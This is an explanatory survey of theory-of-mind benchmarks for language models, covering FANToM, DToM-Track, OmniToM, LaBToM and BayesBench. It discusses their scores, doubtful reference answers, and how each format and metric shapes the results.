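*MIMESIS* (October 2026) includes FANToM scores for some later models, with 93.0 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 84.7 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.5 also scored 93.0, far above its 67.4 in Frei's rerun, probably because *MIMESIS* reports average accuracy on single questions. If so, its scores do not show whether the newer models are more consistent than those Frei tested.

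Ditto-8B, a much smaller model, scored 94.7 on FANToM in the same comparison, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. But on Hi-ToM, which tests beliefs about beliefs, it scored 77.3 to GPT-5.5's 84.7. A high average on FANToM evidently doesn't guarantee an equally good result on other belief questions.

Other recent papers also leave out the "All" score. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses plain accuracy on 1,086 FANToM questions, and *PICTURE* (2026) uses it on 1,540 belief questions. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) keeps only belief questions with two options, where guessing scores 50%. Claude 3 Opus did well on this form of question while getting almost every information-access list wrong.

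### Two kinds of failure

Frei also describes two main kinds of failure by the models. One is ignoring who was absent. In one conversation, Josue talks about how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities. Nathaniel joins only afterwards and describes a different experience. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that Nathaniel knew Josue's story because Josue had told it to the group.

The other kind of failure is requiring explicit confirmation of a belief. Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are discussing support networks when Tatianna joins and explains how she has used her own difficulties to help others. Jada replies that Tatianna has turned a challenge into an opportunity. GPT-5.5 would not attribute the corresponding belief to Cash unless he stated it. Frei considers this too cautious, since Cash heard the exchange. Models also leave people out of lists because of the same caution.

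Models already made both errors in 2023, more often listing people who had been away than leaving out people who had been present. Step-by-step reasoning made them list fewer absent people, but most then left out more people who had been present. Newer models' caution about listing people may therefore be a side effect of the reasoning that helps them notice absences.

It may also reflect a different idea of what it takes to know something. FANToM assumes that everyone present takes in everything anyone says, though in real life someone can sit through a conversation without listening. Jung and colleagues stated a similar rule in their prompt, but the questions in Kim and colleagues' published examples don't mention it. FANToM also assumes that speakers tell the truth, as *Mind Your Theory* (2024) points out, so a model that doubted a speaker would lose points.

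Some errors have little to do with beliefs. *Mind the Perspective* describes an item in which Victor leaves, Nyla and Jude go on talking, and Victor returns. The question is who Victor believes joined the conversation later, and the reference answer is Victor himself. The model correctly recorded what Victor had witnessed, including his return, but failed to connect "joined the conversation later" with "returned".

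### When the reference answer is doubtful

In one conversation Frei examined, Elena hears Collin describe his family's New Year's Eve tradition, and then she leaves. Nina comes in next and announces that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is about what Collin believes Nina knows. The reference answer is that he believes she doesn't know the tradition, because she wasn't there when he explained it. The model answered that he believes she does know it, because he seems to mistake her for Elena.

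The model's answer is at least as good as the reference answer. Nina was absent, but the question is about Collin's view, and he appears to think he is talking to someone who heard him. Second-order questions in FANToM normally avoid this problem because everyone knows who is in the room. Linda knows Kailey was away, so Linda's view of what Kailey knows matches the facts.

The mix-up probably comes from how Kim and colleagues generated the conversations. In their prompt, a person who joins "comes back after leaving the conversation". If the program chose Nina when she had not been there before, InstructGPT would still have had her announce her return. It would then have written Collin's greeting to fit a newcomer who claims to be back just after Elena has left.

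Other reference answers are doubtful because, as *Mind Your Theory* notes, some questions contradict their own answers. One of Kim and colleagues' published examples asks, "What does Alec believe are the types of funds Hazel has been investing in?" The reference answer is that Alec doesn't know, although the wording implies that he has a belief about them.

In another published example, Gina is away when Anna says she kept going during hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. Gina returns and hears Anna say that she likes upbeat music when she exercises. The reference answer is that Gina believes Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs. Gina might well infer that, but she might equally have no opinion about workouts she never heard described.

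Doubtful items are a particular problem for the "All" score, because one bad reference answer can make a model fail a set even if it got everything else right. They may also explain some of the four sets that the students failed.

A commenter on Frei's rerun argued that cases like Nina's involve competing readings of who is in the conversation and what role each person plays. FANToM's correct answers depend on who had access to the information, while the model's answer depended on whom Collin thought he was talking to. A model that answers wrong may therefore have followed a different reading consistently rather than lost track, and a test that scores only the answer can't show which happened. The commenter expected this problem to grow as tests become more realistic.

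Frei agreed and suggested that such tests might need to evaluate the model's reasoning as well as its answer. That would depend even more on the grader, which would have to judge whether an unexpected reading was reasonable. For an item like Nina's, it would be simpler to first ask the model who Collin thinks has just come in.

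## DToM-Track and OmniToM: following beliefs from one moment to the next

BigToM and FANToM test whether a model can infer what someone believes at a single moment, usually after that person has missed something. In ordinary conversation, people also change their minds, and what they believed before can matter. For example, a shop assistant who remembers that a customer used to believe returns were impossible will understand why the customer threw away the packaging.

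*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) introduced DToM-Track, which tests whether models can follow beliefs as they change. It uses multiple-choice questions about a belief before and after an update. OmniToM, another 2026 test, has the model write down all the relevant beliefs in a story, including outdated ones.

### Conversations with scheduled changes of mind

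Language models write DToM-Track's conversations from a plan. The plan describes two people with different roles and goals, and gives each a starting belief and some information that the other lacks. It also schedules belief updates, listing for each one the turn, the speaker, the old belief, the new belief and the cause, such as a correction or a change of goal. A conversation has ten turns, numbered 0 to 9, and the updates come at turn 4 or later.

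Llama-3-70B-Instruct then plays both speakers. Before each spoken line, it writes a bracketed thought that the other speaker doesn't see, beginning with words such as "I believe that". This technique, called inner speech, comes from an earlier test, *ToMATO* (2025). At a scheduled turn, the speaker has instructions to put the new belief in the thought and signal the change aloud with a phrase such as "Actually" or "Wait". A tracker logs each thought with its turn and keeps the old belief in the log when a new one replaces it. The reference answers come from this log, so nobody has to infer the speakers' beliefs afterwards.

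The log is only useful if the conversation reveals the same beliefs, and language models also check this. One of them looks for belief updates in the finished conversation. Nguyen and colleagues keep the conversation only if this model finds every scheduled update and its F1 score exceeds 0.5. F1 combines precision, here the share of detected updates that were on the schedule, with recall, the share of scheduled updates that the model detected:

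F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If recall is 1, F1 exceeds 0.5 once precision is just over one third. A conversation could therefore pass with nearly two unscheduled changes of mind for every scheduled one, and a question about when a belief changed might then have more than one good answer.

A model also checks that each question is clear, that its reference answer follows from the conversation, and that the other options are plausible but wrong. This check may be unreliable for questions about earlier beliefs, which are the ones of most interest. If models are bad at working out those beliefs, the checking model will sometimes reject a correct reference answer. This may partly explain why the final set has only 340 questions about beliefs before an update and 527 about beliefs after it. Nguyen and colleagues report no human check of the questions and no human scores.

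### Before, after and when

In Nguyen and colleagues' example, Alex wants to book a table at Bella's Bistro for an anniversary dinner and assumes the restaurant takes same-day bookings. Ben, the manager, knows it requires 24 hours' notice. Alex learns this at turn 4. DToM-Track includes three new kinds of question about such a change.

| Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|
| Before turn 3, what did Alex believe about reservations? | The restaurant accepts same-day bookings |
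| After turn 4, what does Alex believe about reservations? | The restaurant requires 24 hours' notice |
| At which turn did Alex's belief change? | Turn 3–4 |

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The options for the first two questions include both of Alex's beliefs. A model that always chose the latest belief would get every "after" question right and every "before" question wrong, and the no-change baseline would do the reverse.

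These three kinds make up only a quarter of the 5,794 questions. The rest ask what a speaker believed at a given turn, what one speaker wrongly assumes about the other, or what one thinks the other believes. "Belief" has a broad meaning here, since more than half of the questions are about intentions or desires.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the six models tested.

| Model | Before | After | When | False belief | All questions |
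|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Mistral Large | 40.0 | 65.7 | 75.1 | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.6 | 68.5 | 75.0 | 45.9 | 55.1 |
| Ministral 14B | 30.0 | 64.9 | 77.8 | 42.0 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.1 | 57.9 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.6 | 55.0 | 53.6 | 34.0 | 35.7 |
| Average | 27.7 | 63.9 | 67.5 | 44.7 | 49.8 |

Models averaged 47.2% on second-order questions and about 50% on questions about a given turn. The "before" questions were by far the hardest. Models averaged 27.7% on them, barely above chance. With 340 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of up to about five points, far too small to explain the gap between "before" and "after" questions.

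The high scores on "when" questions may overstate how well models track beliefs, because speakers mark their scheduled updates with phrases such as "I just realized". A model could often find the right turn by looking for such a phrase. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that these markers may help models, but they did not test the conversations without them.

### Do models forget the earlier belief?

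Nguyen and colleagues suggest an explanation from research on human memory. Recent information weighs more heavily in people's judgments (recency), and new information can make it harder to retrieve what it replaced (interference). On this account, the model once had Alex's first belief available, but the second belief now makes the first harder to retrieve.

The two smallest models fit this account. They scored 12% and 16% on what Alex used to believe, below the 25% expected from guessing. They must have favored a wrong option, probably Alex's new belief, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report which wrong options the models chose.

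Studies of plain recall show the opposite pattern. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models lists that assigned a value to each of 46 categories and then replaced it repeatedly. "Visual art", for instance, might change from impressionism to baroque. They then asked for either the first or the latest value. With two replacements per category, models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 299, they recalled 25% of the first values but only 3% of the latest. Over the whole range, every model remembered first values better. *Unable to Forget* (2025) also found that models asked for the newest value return old ones more often as updates accumulate.

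Language models therefore have no general tendency to let new information displace old. DToM-Track conversations are also short, with far fewer updates than it takes to seriously impair plain recall. Small models are a partial exception. Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in both studies, recalled only 59% of first values after two replacements, though this is still much better than its 12% on "before" questions.

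A simpler explanation is that Alex's first belief is harder to infer from the conversation than the later one. Ben states the 24-hour rule aloud, and Alex accepts it. The earlier assumption may show only in a request for a table tonight. A model that fails to infer it will probably pick the option mentioned in the conversation, which would also produce scores below chance. This explanation depends on whether the models' prompts included the inner speech, which Nguyen and colleagues do not specify. If the prompts did include it, the models could read Alex's first belief directly, and the case for a memory problem is much stronger.

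A researcher could separate the two explanations by cutting the conversation off just before the update and asking what Alex believes now, so that nothing later could interfere. If the score stayed low, that would suggest a problem with inference, while a sharp rise would support Nguyen and colleagues. Jung and colleagues did something similar when they deleted the events a character had missed.

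The wording of the questions may add to the difficulty. The general template asks for a speaker's belief, desire or other mental state "before the update" at a certain turn, without naming a topic such as reservations. A speaker usually has several beliefs at once, so a reader could pick the wrong one. Without human scores, it is hard to know how many errors come from the wording.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the problem is not only a matter of model size, because larger models have it too. The gap between "after" and "before" is smaller in the larger models, though, at 26 points for Mistral Large and 30 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 35 to 46 for the other four. Chattaraj and Raj likewise found that larger models recall first values better. Two reasoning models in their study, o1 and o3, still recalled every first value after 299 replacements. None of DToM-Track's six models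 is a reasoning model, so its results are weak evidence of how current systems would do.

If memory is part of the problem, writing beliefs down should help. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (2025) introduced DynToM, a test made up of series of five connected scenes. Each series follows two characters and has 71 questions. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that keeps an explicit record of the characters' mental states from scene to scene. It answered 96.5% of 1,420 DynToM questions correctly, well above the best general-purpose model in the comparison. This is encouraging, but those questions correspond to only 20 of the test's 1,100 series, and the system differs from an ordinary model in ways besides its record-keeping.

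### Turning a story into a record of beliefs

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) tested models on writing the record itself. The models had to list what is true in each of 895 short stories from ToMBench and what each character believes. In one sample story, Alice and Bob are in a room with an object in a box. Bob leaves, and Alice moves the object to a safe. The reference record has 21 entries, including these six.

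| Holder | Belief | True? | Outdated or about the past? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | The object is in the safe | Yes | No |
| Alice | The object is in the box | Yes | Yes |
| Alice | The object is in the safe | Yes | No |
| Alice | Bob thinks the object is in the box | Yes | No |
| Bob | The object is in the box | No | Yes |
| Bob | Alice thinks the object is in the box | No | Yes |

"World" marks facts that the narrator states. Alice's two beliefs about the object show that she updated her belief, while Bob has only the outdated one. The order of the entries and the label in the last column represent time, but the record doesn't include when a belief changed.

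Models first read the story and write the list of beliefs. They then receive the reference list and label each entry on seven points, such as whether the belief is true, who else knows it, how the holder acquired it, and whether it is outdated. The reference lists contain 22,343 entries, about 25 per story.

People wrote the records for 21 more stories. Bawatneh and colleagues used these to choose a model to write the records for the other 895, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the human records. They did not have people audit the finished set.

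### Matching a model's record to the reference

Two correct records can differ in wording, or one can split a belief that the other states in a single sentence, so GPT-5 judges which entries mean the same thing. Entries can match only if they attribute the belief to the same person. Precision is the share of the model's entries that match a reference entry, recall is the share of reference entries that the model covered, and F1 combines them as before.

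In an example from Bawatneh and colleagues, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office that her colleague Xiao Li occupies. The model wrote six entries, all of which matched the reference, so its precision was 1. Those entries covered five of the reference's six, leaving out that the two women are colleagues, so its recall was 5/6 and its F1 about 0.91.

The table gives F1 in percent for the first stage. Its last column shows how often the same models correctly answered ToMBench's multiple-choice questions about the stories.

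| Model | All entries | World facts | Beliefs about the world | Beliefs about beliefs | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.0 | 81.1 | 48.0 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56.5 | 86.1 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8 | 80.8 | 51.5 | 46.5 | 77.3 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 53.5 | 78.8 | 42.0 | 41.3 | 73.5 |
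| Qwen3 32B | 51.6 | 78.9 | 38.8 | 45.1 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 57.4 | 46.0 | 48.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7 | 71.2 | 36.6 | 43.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 31.4 | 60.8 |

Every model did better on world facts than on characters' beliefs, often by 30 points or more. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that models can usually recover what happened but have trouble working out which characters know it.

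Part of the drop probably also occurs because a story contains a limited number of stated facts, while the list of things a character believes has no natural end. Alice also believes, for example, that the room has a floor. The model has to guess which beliefs Claude included in the reference, and a sensible choice that differs from Claude's lowers its score.

Instructions therefore made a large difference. On the 21 stories with human records, four models gained 13 to 22 points when the prompt added two worked examples and a description of what a good record contains. The stories and models were the same, so much of the shortfall came from the shorter prompt not making clear what kind of record to write. Even Claude, with the fuller prompt, reached an F1 of only 72.9 against the human records, which is a more realistic upper reference than 100 for the scores in the table.

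The number of entries a model writes also affects its score. Mistral Large wrote 8,785, 39% as many as the reference, and 86% of them matched. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 24,258, of which 55% matched, and scored slightly higher. A model that listed ten of the 25 entries in a typical reference without any mistakes would have an F1 of 57%.

The rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute scores, which also depend on the judge and on the model that wrote the references. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 as judge with Llama 3.3 70B, which agrees less often with people, F1 rose by 14 to 19 points, but only the two Mistral models switched places among the five compared. Replacing Claude's references with ones by Mistral Large raised scores by 2 to 7 points and swapped two neighbouring pairs in the ranking.

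When labelling, models don't have to choose what to include, because they all receive the same entries. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 86% of labels correct. The label for outdated or past beliefs is the most relevant to belief updates, and the models differed widely on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 71% of the 721 entries with this label, GPT-5 65%, Mistral Small 0.5% and Llama 3.3 70B none.

The overall accuracy for this group of labels hides the difference because about 92% of the entries are labeled "neutral", so a model that never marks anything as outdated can still score around 92%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 91.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 87.1%. Llama did correctly label 65% of false beliefs as false, so it may have detected outdated beliefs without using the "outdated" label.

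### Errors behind correct answers

Bawatneh and colleagues give several examples in which a model answered every multiple-choice question about a story correctly but made a mistake in its record. In one, Xiao Gang and Zhang Wei find a shirt in a box. Zhang Wei leaves, and Xiao Gang moves the shirt to a drawer. Llama 3.3 70B answered all six questions correctly, including where Xiao Gang expects Zhang Wei to look (the box). But it recorded Xiao Gang as believing that Zhang Wei knows about the move.

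In another story, Mistral Large missed a change in belief. Linda's supervisor praises the new printer as the best in the industry, and she looks forward to using it. After an hour of error messages, she gets a page out and says that the printer really is super easy to use. Mistral Large chose the answer that she was mocking the printer, but recorded that she believes it is easy to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a similar mistake with a joke. Bohan sees Xiuya's huge dog and tells her she has an elephant. The model recognised the joke when answering the multiple-choice question, but then recorded that Bohan believes Xiuya has an elephant and no dog.

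Linda's case reverses the usual failure in DToM-Track, where models identify the new belief but miss the old one. In both tests, though, the model may be following what the text states outright. Alex's new belief is spoken aloud in DToM-Track, while Linda says the opposite of what she now thinks.

A record can also help explain a wrong answer. In a story where corn is moved from a box to a briefcase while Xiao Ming is absent, Llama 3.1 8B answered that he would look in the briefcase. The model had recorded that he knew about the move, which suggests that it lost track of who was there.

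The models wrote their records separately from their answers, so a record doesn't show the reasoning behind an answer. Bawatneh and colleagues also chose these cases as illustrations and do not report how often correct answers go with faulty records. A rough check is to compare how the nine models rank on records and on multiple choice. The rank correlation between F1 on the records and multiple-choice accuracy is only 0.40, but it rises to 0.81 without Gemma 3 27B, which came second on records and last on multiple choice, behind two models with 8 billion parameters. The other eight models rank similarly in both formats.

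### Counting errors in a team's conversation

OmniToM's stories are a few sentences long and written for testing. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, by Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, applies the same idea to recordings of people working together. A searcher walks through a building looking for coloured boxes while a director guides the searcher by audio, using a map that contains errors. The study covers six conversations with 1,142 utterances in total.

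After every utterance, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 8.5B updated a record of what the searcher and the director each believed, wanted and had committed to, and what each thought the other believed. The models read only the transcript. Two students without special training did the same task and settled their disagreements. The reference records came from people who could also watch video from the searcher's head camera.

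A language model then acted as judge, comparing each record with the reference and sorting the differences into four types. An omission is a belief or goal that appears only in the reference. An unsupported belief is one added in the record that the reference neither confirms nor rules out, and a false belief is one that the reference shows to be wrong. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz define a contradiction as the searcher and director holding opposing beliefs, but in their instructions to the judge they define it as a conflict between the record and the reference.

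| Record by | Contradictions | False beliefs | Unsupported beliefs | Omissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 18 | 645 | 394 | 1,238 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 5 | 446 | 1 | 1,265 |
| Untrained humans | 958 | 3 | 233 | 383 | 1,577 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 25 | 1,510 | 930 | 3,396 |

The definitions probably explain the low counts of false beliefs. A record that places the searcher in the wrong room contains a false belief, but the judge's instructions describe such a case as a contradiction.

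By the totals, o3-mini and Gemma did better than the students, but each model judged its own record, and Claude judged the students' records. In the manual check of the first conversation, only 52% of the errors Claude had attributed to the students were real, a far lower share than for any of the models' records. The students made 98 confirmed errors in that conversation, Gemma 147, o3-mini 155 and Claude 383, so the students did best there unless the other judges overlooked fewer errors than Claude did.

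Judges can miss errors as well as report false ones. Gemma found a single omission in its own record across all six conversations, while every other record had hundreds. Gemma may have recorded nearly everything in the reference, or it may be bad at detecting omissions. Using the same judge for all four records would make the comparison much fairer.

Some omissions were unavoidable because the video showed things that nobody mentioned aloud. Some beliefs were also hard to classify as unsupported. When the director asked whether there was a cubicle on the right and a door straight ahead, o3-mini added that the director's goal was to confirm features of the building in order to navigate accurately. This is a reasonable reading of the question, but the judge counted it as unsupported because the reference included no such goal. The students added far fewer unsupported beliefs, perhaps because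 they had better judgment or just because they tended to write less.

### What each format rewards

A multiple-choice question identifies which belief matters and includes the correct answer among the options, so the model only has to pick it over a few others. The format makes scoring easy and consistent, but a model can get full marks while misrepresenting a belief that no question covers, as Llama 3.3 70B did with the shirt.

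A full record exposes such mistakes, but it also tests whether the model includes the same things as whoever wrote the reference. F1 penalises a short record even if every entry is right. But Kowalyshyn and Scheutz count errors per utterance, regardless of how many beliefs the record contains, so a cautious model that mostly writes "no change" can lose marks for little except omissions.

A test could avoid much of this by giving the model a fixed list of statements about each character's beliefs and asking whether each one is true. For the shirt story, the list would include "Xiao Gang thinks that Zhang Wei knows about the move". FANToM's yes/no questions do this for a single fact. OmniToM's labelling stage comes close, but its list contains only beliefs the characters hold according to the reference, so a model never has to reject a belief that a character doesn't hold.

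Such a list would still record every belief as either present or absent. Alex might have thought a same-day booking would probably be fine, and a test could capture that uncertainty only by asking for a probability or a position on a scale.

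## LaBToM and BayesBench: beliefs held to a degree

People can become more or less confident of something without changing their minds about it. Bayes' rule can provide reference answers for how much their confidence should change, as it did earlier for Sally and the two bags of marbles.

### An observer who misses a draw

A longer invented example shows how a model can go wrong. Bag A has 70% red marbles and bag B has 30%, and the rest in each bag are blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin, then draws three marbles from it, putting each one back before the next draw. They come out red, red and blue.

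The calculation is easiest with odds, here the probability of bag A divided by the probability of bag B:

new odds = old odds × P(colour drawn | bag A) / P(colour drawn | bag B)

The odds for bag A start at 1. Each red marble multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each blue marble by 3/7. One red marble and the blue one cancel out, which leaves odds of 7/3, or a probability of 0.7.

Sally watches too, but she is out of the room for the second draw. She has seen one red marble and one blue, so her probability should return to 0.5. Knowing that she missed a draw doesn't change this, because she can't tell what colour it was.

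| Draw | Probability of bag A for someone who saw everything | For Sally |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Red, while Sally is out | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Blue | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A model that gives 0.7 for Sally at the end has updated correctly, but from the wrong person's evidence. The right answer is 0.5, but giving it doesn't prove that a model tracked Sally's belief, because the no-change baseline also gives 0.5. Asking after every draw exposes both mistakes, because the first model would give 0.84 after the second draw and the baseline would give 0.5 throughout.

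### Inferring beliefs from a player's moves

Outside such examples, an observer often has to infer people's beliefs from their actions. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) used a maze game to study how people do this. They also wrote a program, LaBToM, to predict people's judgments.

In the game, a player tries to reach one of four gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each door needs a key of the same colour, and the keys may be inside closed boxes. The player can see the whole maze but not what is in the boxes. The people watching can't see inside the boxes either, and they don't know which gem the player wants.

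First, 42 people watched animations of the game and wrote sentences about the player's beliefs. Then 198 others rated a selection of these sentences from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) at several points in each animation. One group rated sentences about the player's current beliefs, and the other rated sentences about the player's initial beliefs. Ying and colleagues rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

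The sentence "The player thinks there might be a key in box 3" describes how confident the player is, while the rating measures how confident the observer is that the sentence is true. An observer who is quite sure that the player is unsure can therefore give the sentence a high rating.

LaBToM starts by listing every combination of a gem the player might want, possible contents of the boxes, and beliefs the player might have started with. There are between 120 and 5,940 combinations per maze. For each one, it simulates a sensible player:

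P(move | belief, goal) ∝ exp(−β × estimated cost)

The cost of a move is the estimated length of the route to the gem after it, averaged over the places where the player thinks the keys might be. A player with a higher β chooses short routes more reliably. When the simulated player looks into a box, the program removes from the player's belief every possibility that the contents rule out.

Bayes' rule then reverses the simulation. Leaving out the contents of the boxes for simplicity:

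P(belief, goal | moves) ∝ P(moves | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

This is BigToM's backward-belief question, asked about a series of actions. To rate a sentence, LaBToM first uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to translate it into a precise statement about probabilities, in which "believes" requires a probability of at least 0.75 and "might" at least 0.2. The program then adds up the weights of the combinations that make the statement true, and adjusts the total so that a sentence with no evidence either way gets 0.5.

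In one maze, the player starts by walking away from box 3. Both people and LaBToM rate "The player believes that box 3 is empty" above 0.5, since a player who expected to find the key there would probably have gone to look. The player then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3, and the ratings fall. Ratings for the claim that the player *initially* believed box 3 was empty fall less, because the player may have believed that or may just have thought box 2 was a better place to look first.

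### Correlation with human ratings

Ying and colleagues compared each set of predictions with the average human ratings by calculating Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(h − h̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²)

Here p is a predicted rating, h is the average human rating of the same sentence, and p̄ and h̄ are their means. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise in a straight line with the human ratings, and around 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

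GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the human participants, with a picture or video of the maze and a description of the player's moves. Their best results, shown in the table, came from prompts that related the moves to nearby objects and included people's ratings of the four other sentences for that maze.

| Predictor | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
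|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| LaBToM without planning | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| LaBToM with an all-knowing player | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The two weakened versions of LaBToM show that the task requires modeling a player who plans and who doesn't know everything. In one, the simulated player doesn't plan, so it heads straight for the gem and never makes a detour to fetch a key. In the other, the player knows from the start where the keys are, so it learns nothing from looking into a box.

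LaBToM had an advantage over the language models because Ying and colleagues chose its settings to fit the same human ratings. The advantage was probably small. Even with the worst-fitting word thresholds they found within a plausible range, the correlation was 0.71.

Agreement was much closer in a simpler version of the task, used in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), where the program reached a correlation of 0.92. In that version, the player knew where the keys were, though the observers did not. The sentences were also simpler, so the difference doesn't come only from having to follow a player who may be mistaken.

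GPT-4o did worse on initial beliefs than on current ones. LaBToM did almost equally well on both kinds of sentence (0.80 and 0.81) when it used hand-made translations, so the human ratings of initial beliefs must have been consistent enough to predict. The models in DToM-Track also struggled with earlier beliefs, and it was unclear whether they had forgotten them or never inferred them. In the maze, nobody states the player's first belief, so GPT-4o is more likely to have failed to infer it than to have forgotten it.

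Correlation does not measure whether predictions are too high overall or too bunched together. Suppose people rate three sentences 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the mean absolute error is 0.3. GPT-4o gave 0.8 or more to many sentences that people found unlikely. If it had raised all its ratings by the same amount, the correlation would not have revealed the error.

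Mean absolute error can mislead too. With hand-made translations, the full LaBToM had a correlation of 0.81 and an error of 0.195. The version without planning had a correlation of only 0.47 but almost the same error, 0.200. One likely reason is that LaBToM uses the ends of the scale more than people do, so it is often too confident even when it ranks the sentences well.

LaBToM's ratings also differed from people's on what counts as knowledge. In one maze, the player walks confidently past boxes 1 and 2 towards box 3. LaBToM counts any true belief as knowledge, so it gives a rating below 0.5 to the statement that the player doesn't know which box contains a red key. People rated the statement above 0.5, apparently because the player had not yet looked. For statements about what the player knew at the start, LaBToM's correlation with people's ratings was only 0.31. A test that took its reference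 answers from LaBToM would therefore mark many human judgments about knowledge as wrong.

### Newer models on similar tasks

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning model o3 on a similar task from an earlier psychology experiment. A student walks across a campus to choose a food truck for lunch but can't see every truck from the start. People rate what the student believes and wants.

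On the belief ratings, o3's answers had a correlation of 0.52 with people's, while those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were close to zero. A program called LIRAS reached 0.80. It has Gemini write a simulation of the scene and the student, then applies Bayes' rule to it. When Gemini had to answer the questions itself from the simulation it had written, the correlation fell to 0.03, so its difficulty was not only in reading the pictures.

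The same study used five versions of the maze game to ask which gem the player wanted, rather than what the player believed. In four of them, o3's correlations were between 0.73 and 0.81, about the same as those between two halves of the human participants. In the fifth, where the player could reuse keys, o3's correlation was only 0.52, compared with 0.80 between the two halves. These results are from 2025, and current models may well do better.

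LIRAS and LaBToM work in small worlds with few possible beliefs. In an emergency, people hold many beliefs that affect one another. A resident who decides that a wildfire threatens her home may also start to think she could be injured. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that gives each belief a probability and updates the probabilities together as new information arrives. The program learns these probabilities from what evacuees did, without anyone labeling the beliefs.

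### Checking a model against its own predictions

Researchers can also use Bayes' rule to test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, without any human ratings. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, did this with stories about Jason, who stands next to a box and about 50 steps from a basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o read what Jason liked and what he believed about the contents, and predicted which container he would open. There were 243 combinations.

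These predictions also imply what the model should infer about someone's beliefs from their actions. Suppose it predicts that Jason will cross the room only if he believes the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes. If it is then told that he crossed the room, it should infer that he believed this. Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate the beliefs implied by GPT-4o's predictions, and found that they agreed poorly with its answers when asked about the beliefs directly.

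Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient check, which only required the inferred belief to lead GPT-4o back to the same action. GPT-4o again fell short of a perfect score. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but an imperfect score on this check doesn't show that.

In a second set of stories with the same logic, the character chose between films starting in 5 and 90 minutes. GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs carried over best, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two settings, compared with 0.48 for its action predictions and 0.18 for its inferences about desires. The tests date from November 2024 and covered only GPT-4o. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that the connection between models' representations of beliefs and their planning of actions is brittle.

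### BayesBench: updating without another person's viewpoint

A model that fails LaBToM's task may have misjudged what the player saw or how much this should change the player's beliefs. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) isolates the updating by giving a model evidence piece by piece and recording the model's own estimates along the way. It doesn't test whether the model can infer what someone else believes, so a high score is not evidence that the model could follow Sally's beliefs about the bags.

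BayesBench's design comes from 1960s experiments in which people saw chips drawn from one of two bags and estimated how likely it was that the chips came from each bag. The benchmark has three kinds of task.

The simplest is estimation. A model sees 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and repeatedly has to predict the next flip. The reference starts from the assumption that every possible bias is equally likely:

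estimate = (1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

After three heads in four flips, for example, it is 4/6, or about 0.67.

In the prediction task, a model receives 50 film ratings from a new user, one at a time, along with profiles of four types of user. It estimates which type the user is and how the user would rate another film. Neutral labels replace the titles and genres, so the model can't rely on what it learned about films in training.

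In the last kind of task, the evidence also depends on how someone presents it. A patient may exaggerate symptoms or play them down, and the model judges how urgent the case is. In another version, someone describes a quarrel while blaming or justifying themselves, and the model predicts whether Reddit users thought that person was at fault. Samanta and colleagues use the urgency labels and Reddit verdicts as reference answers because no formula gives an ideal reasoner's estimates here.

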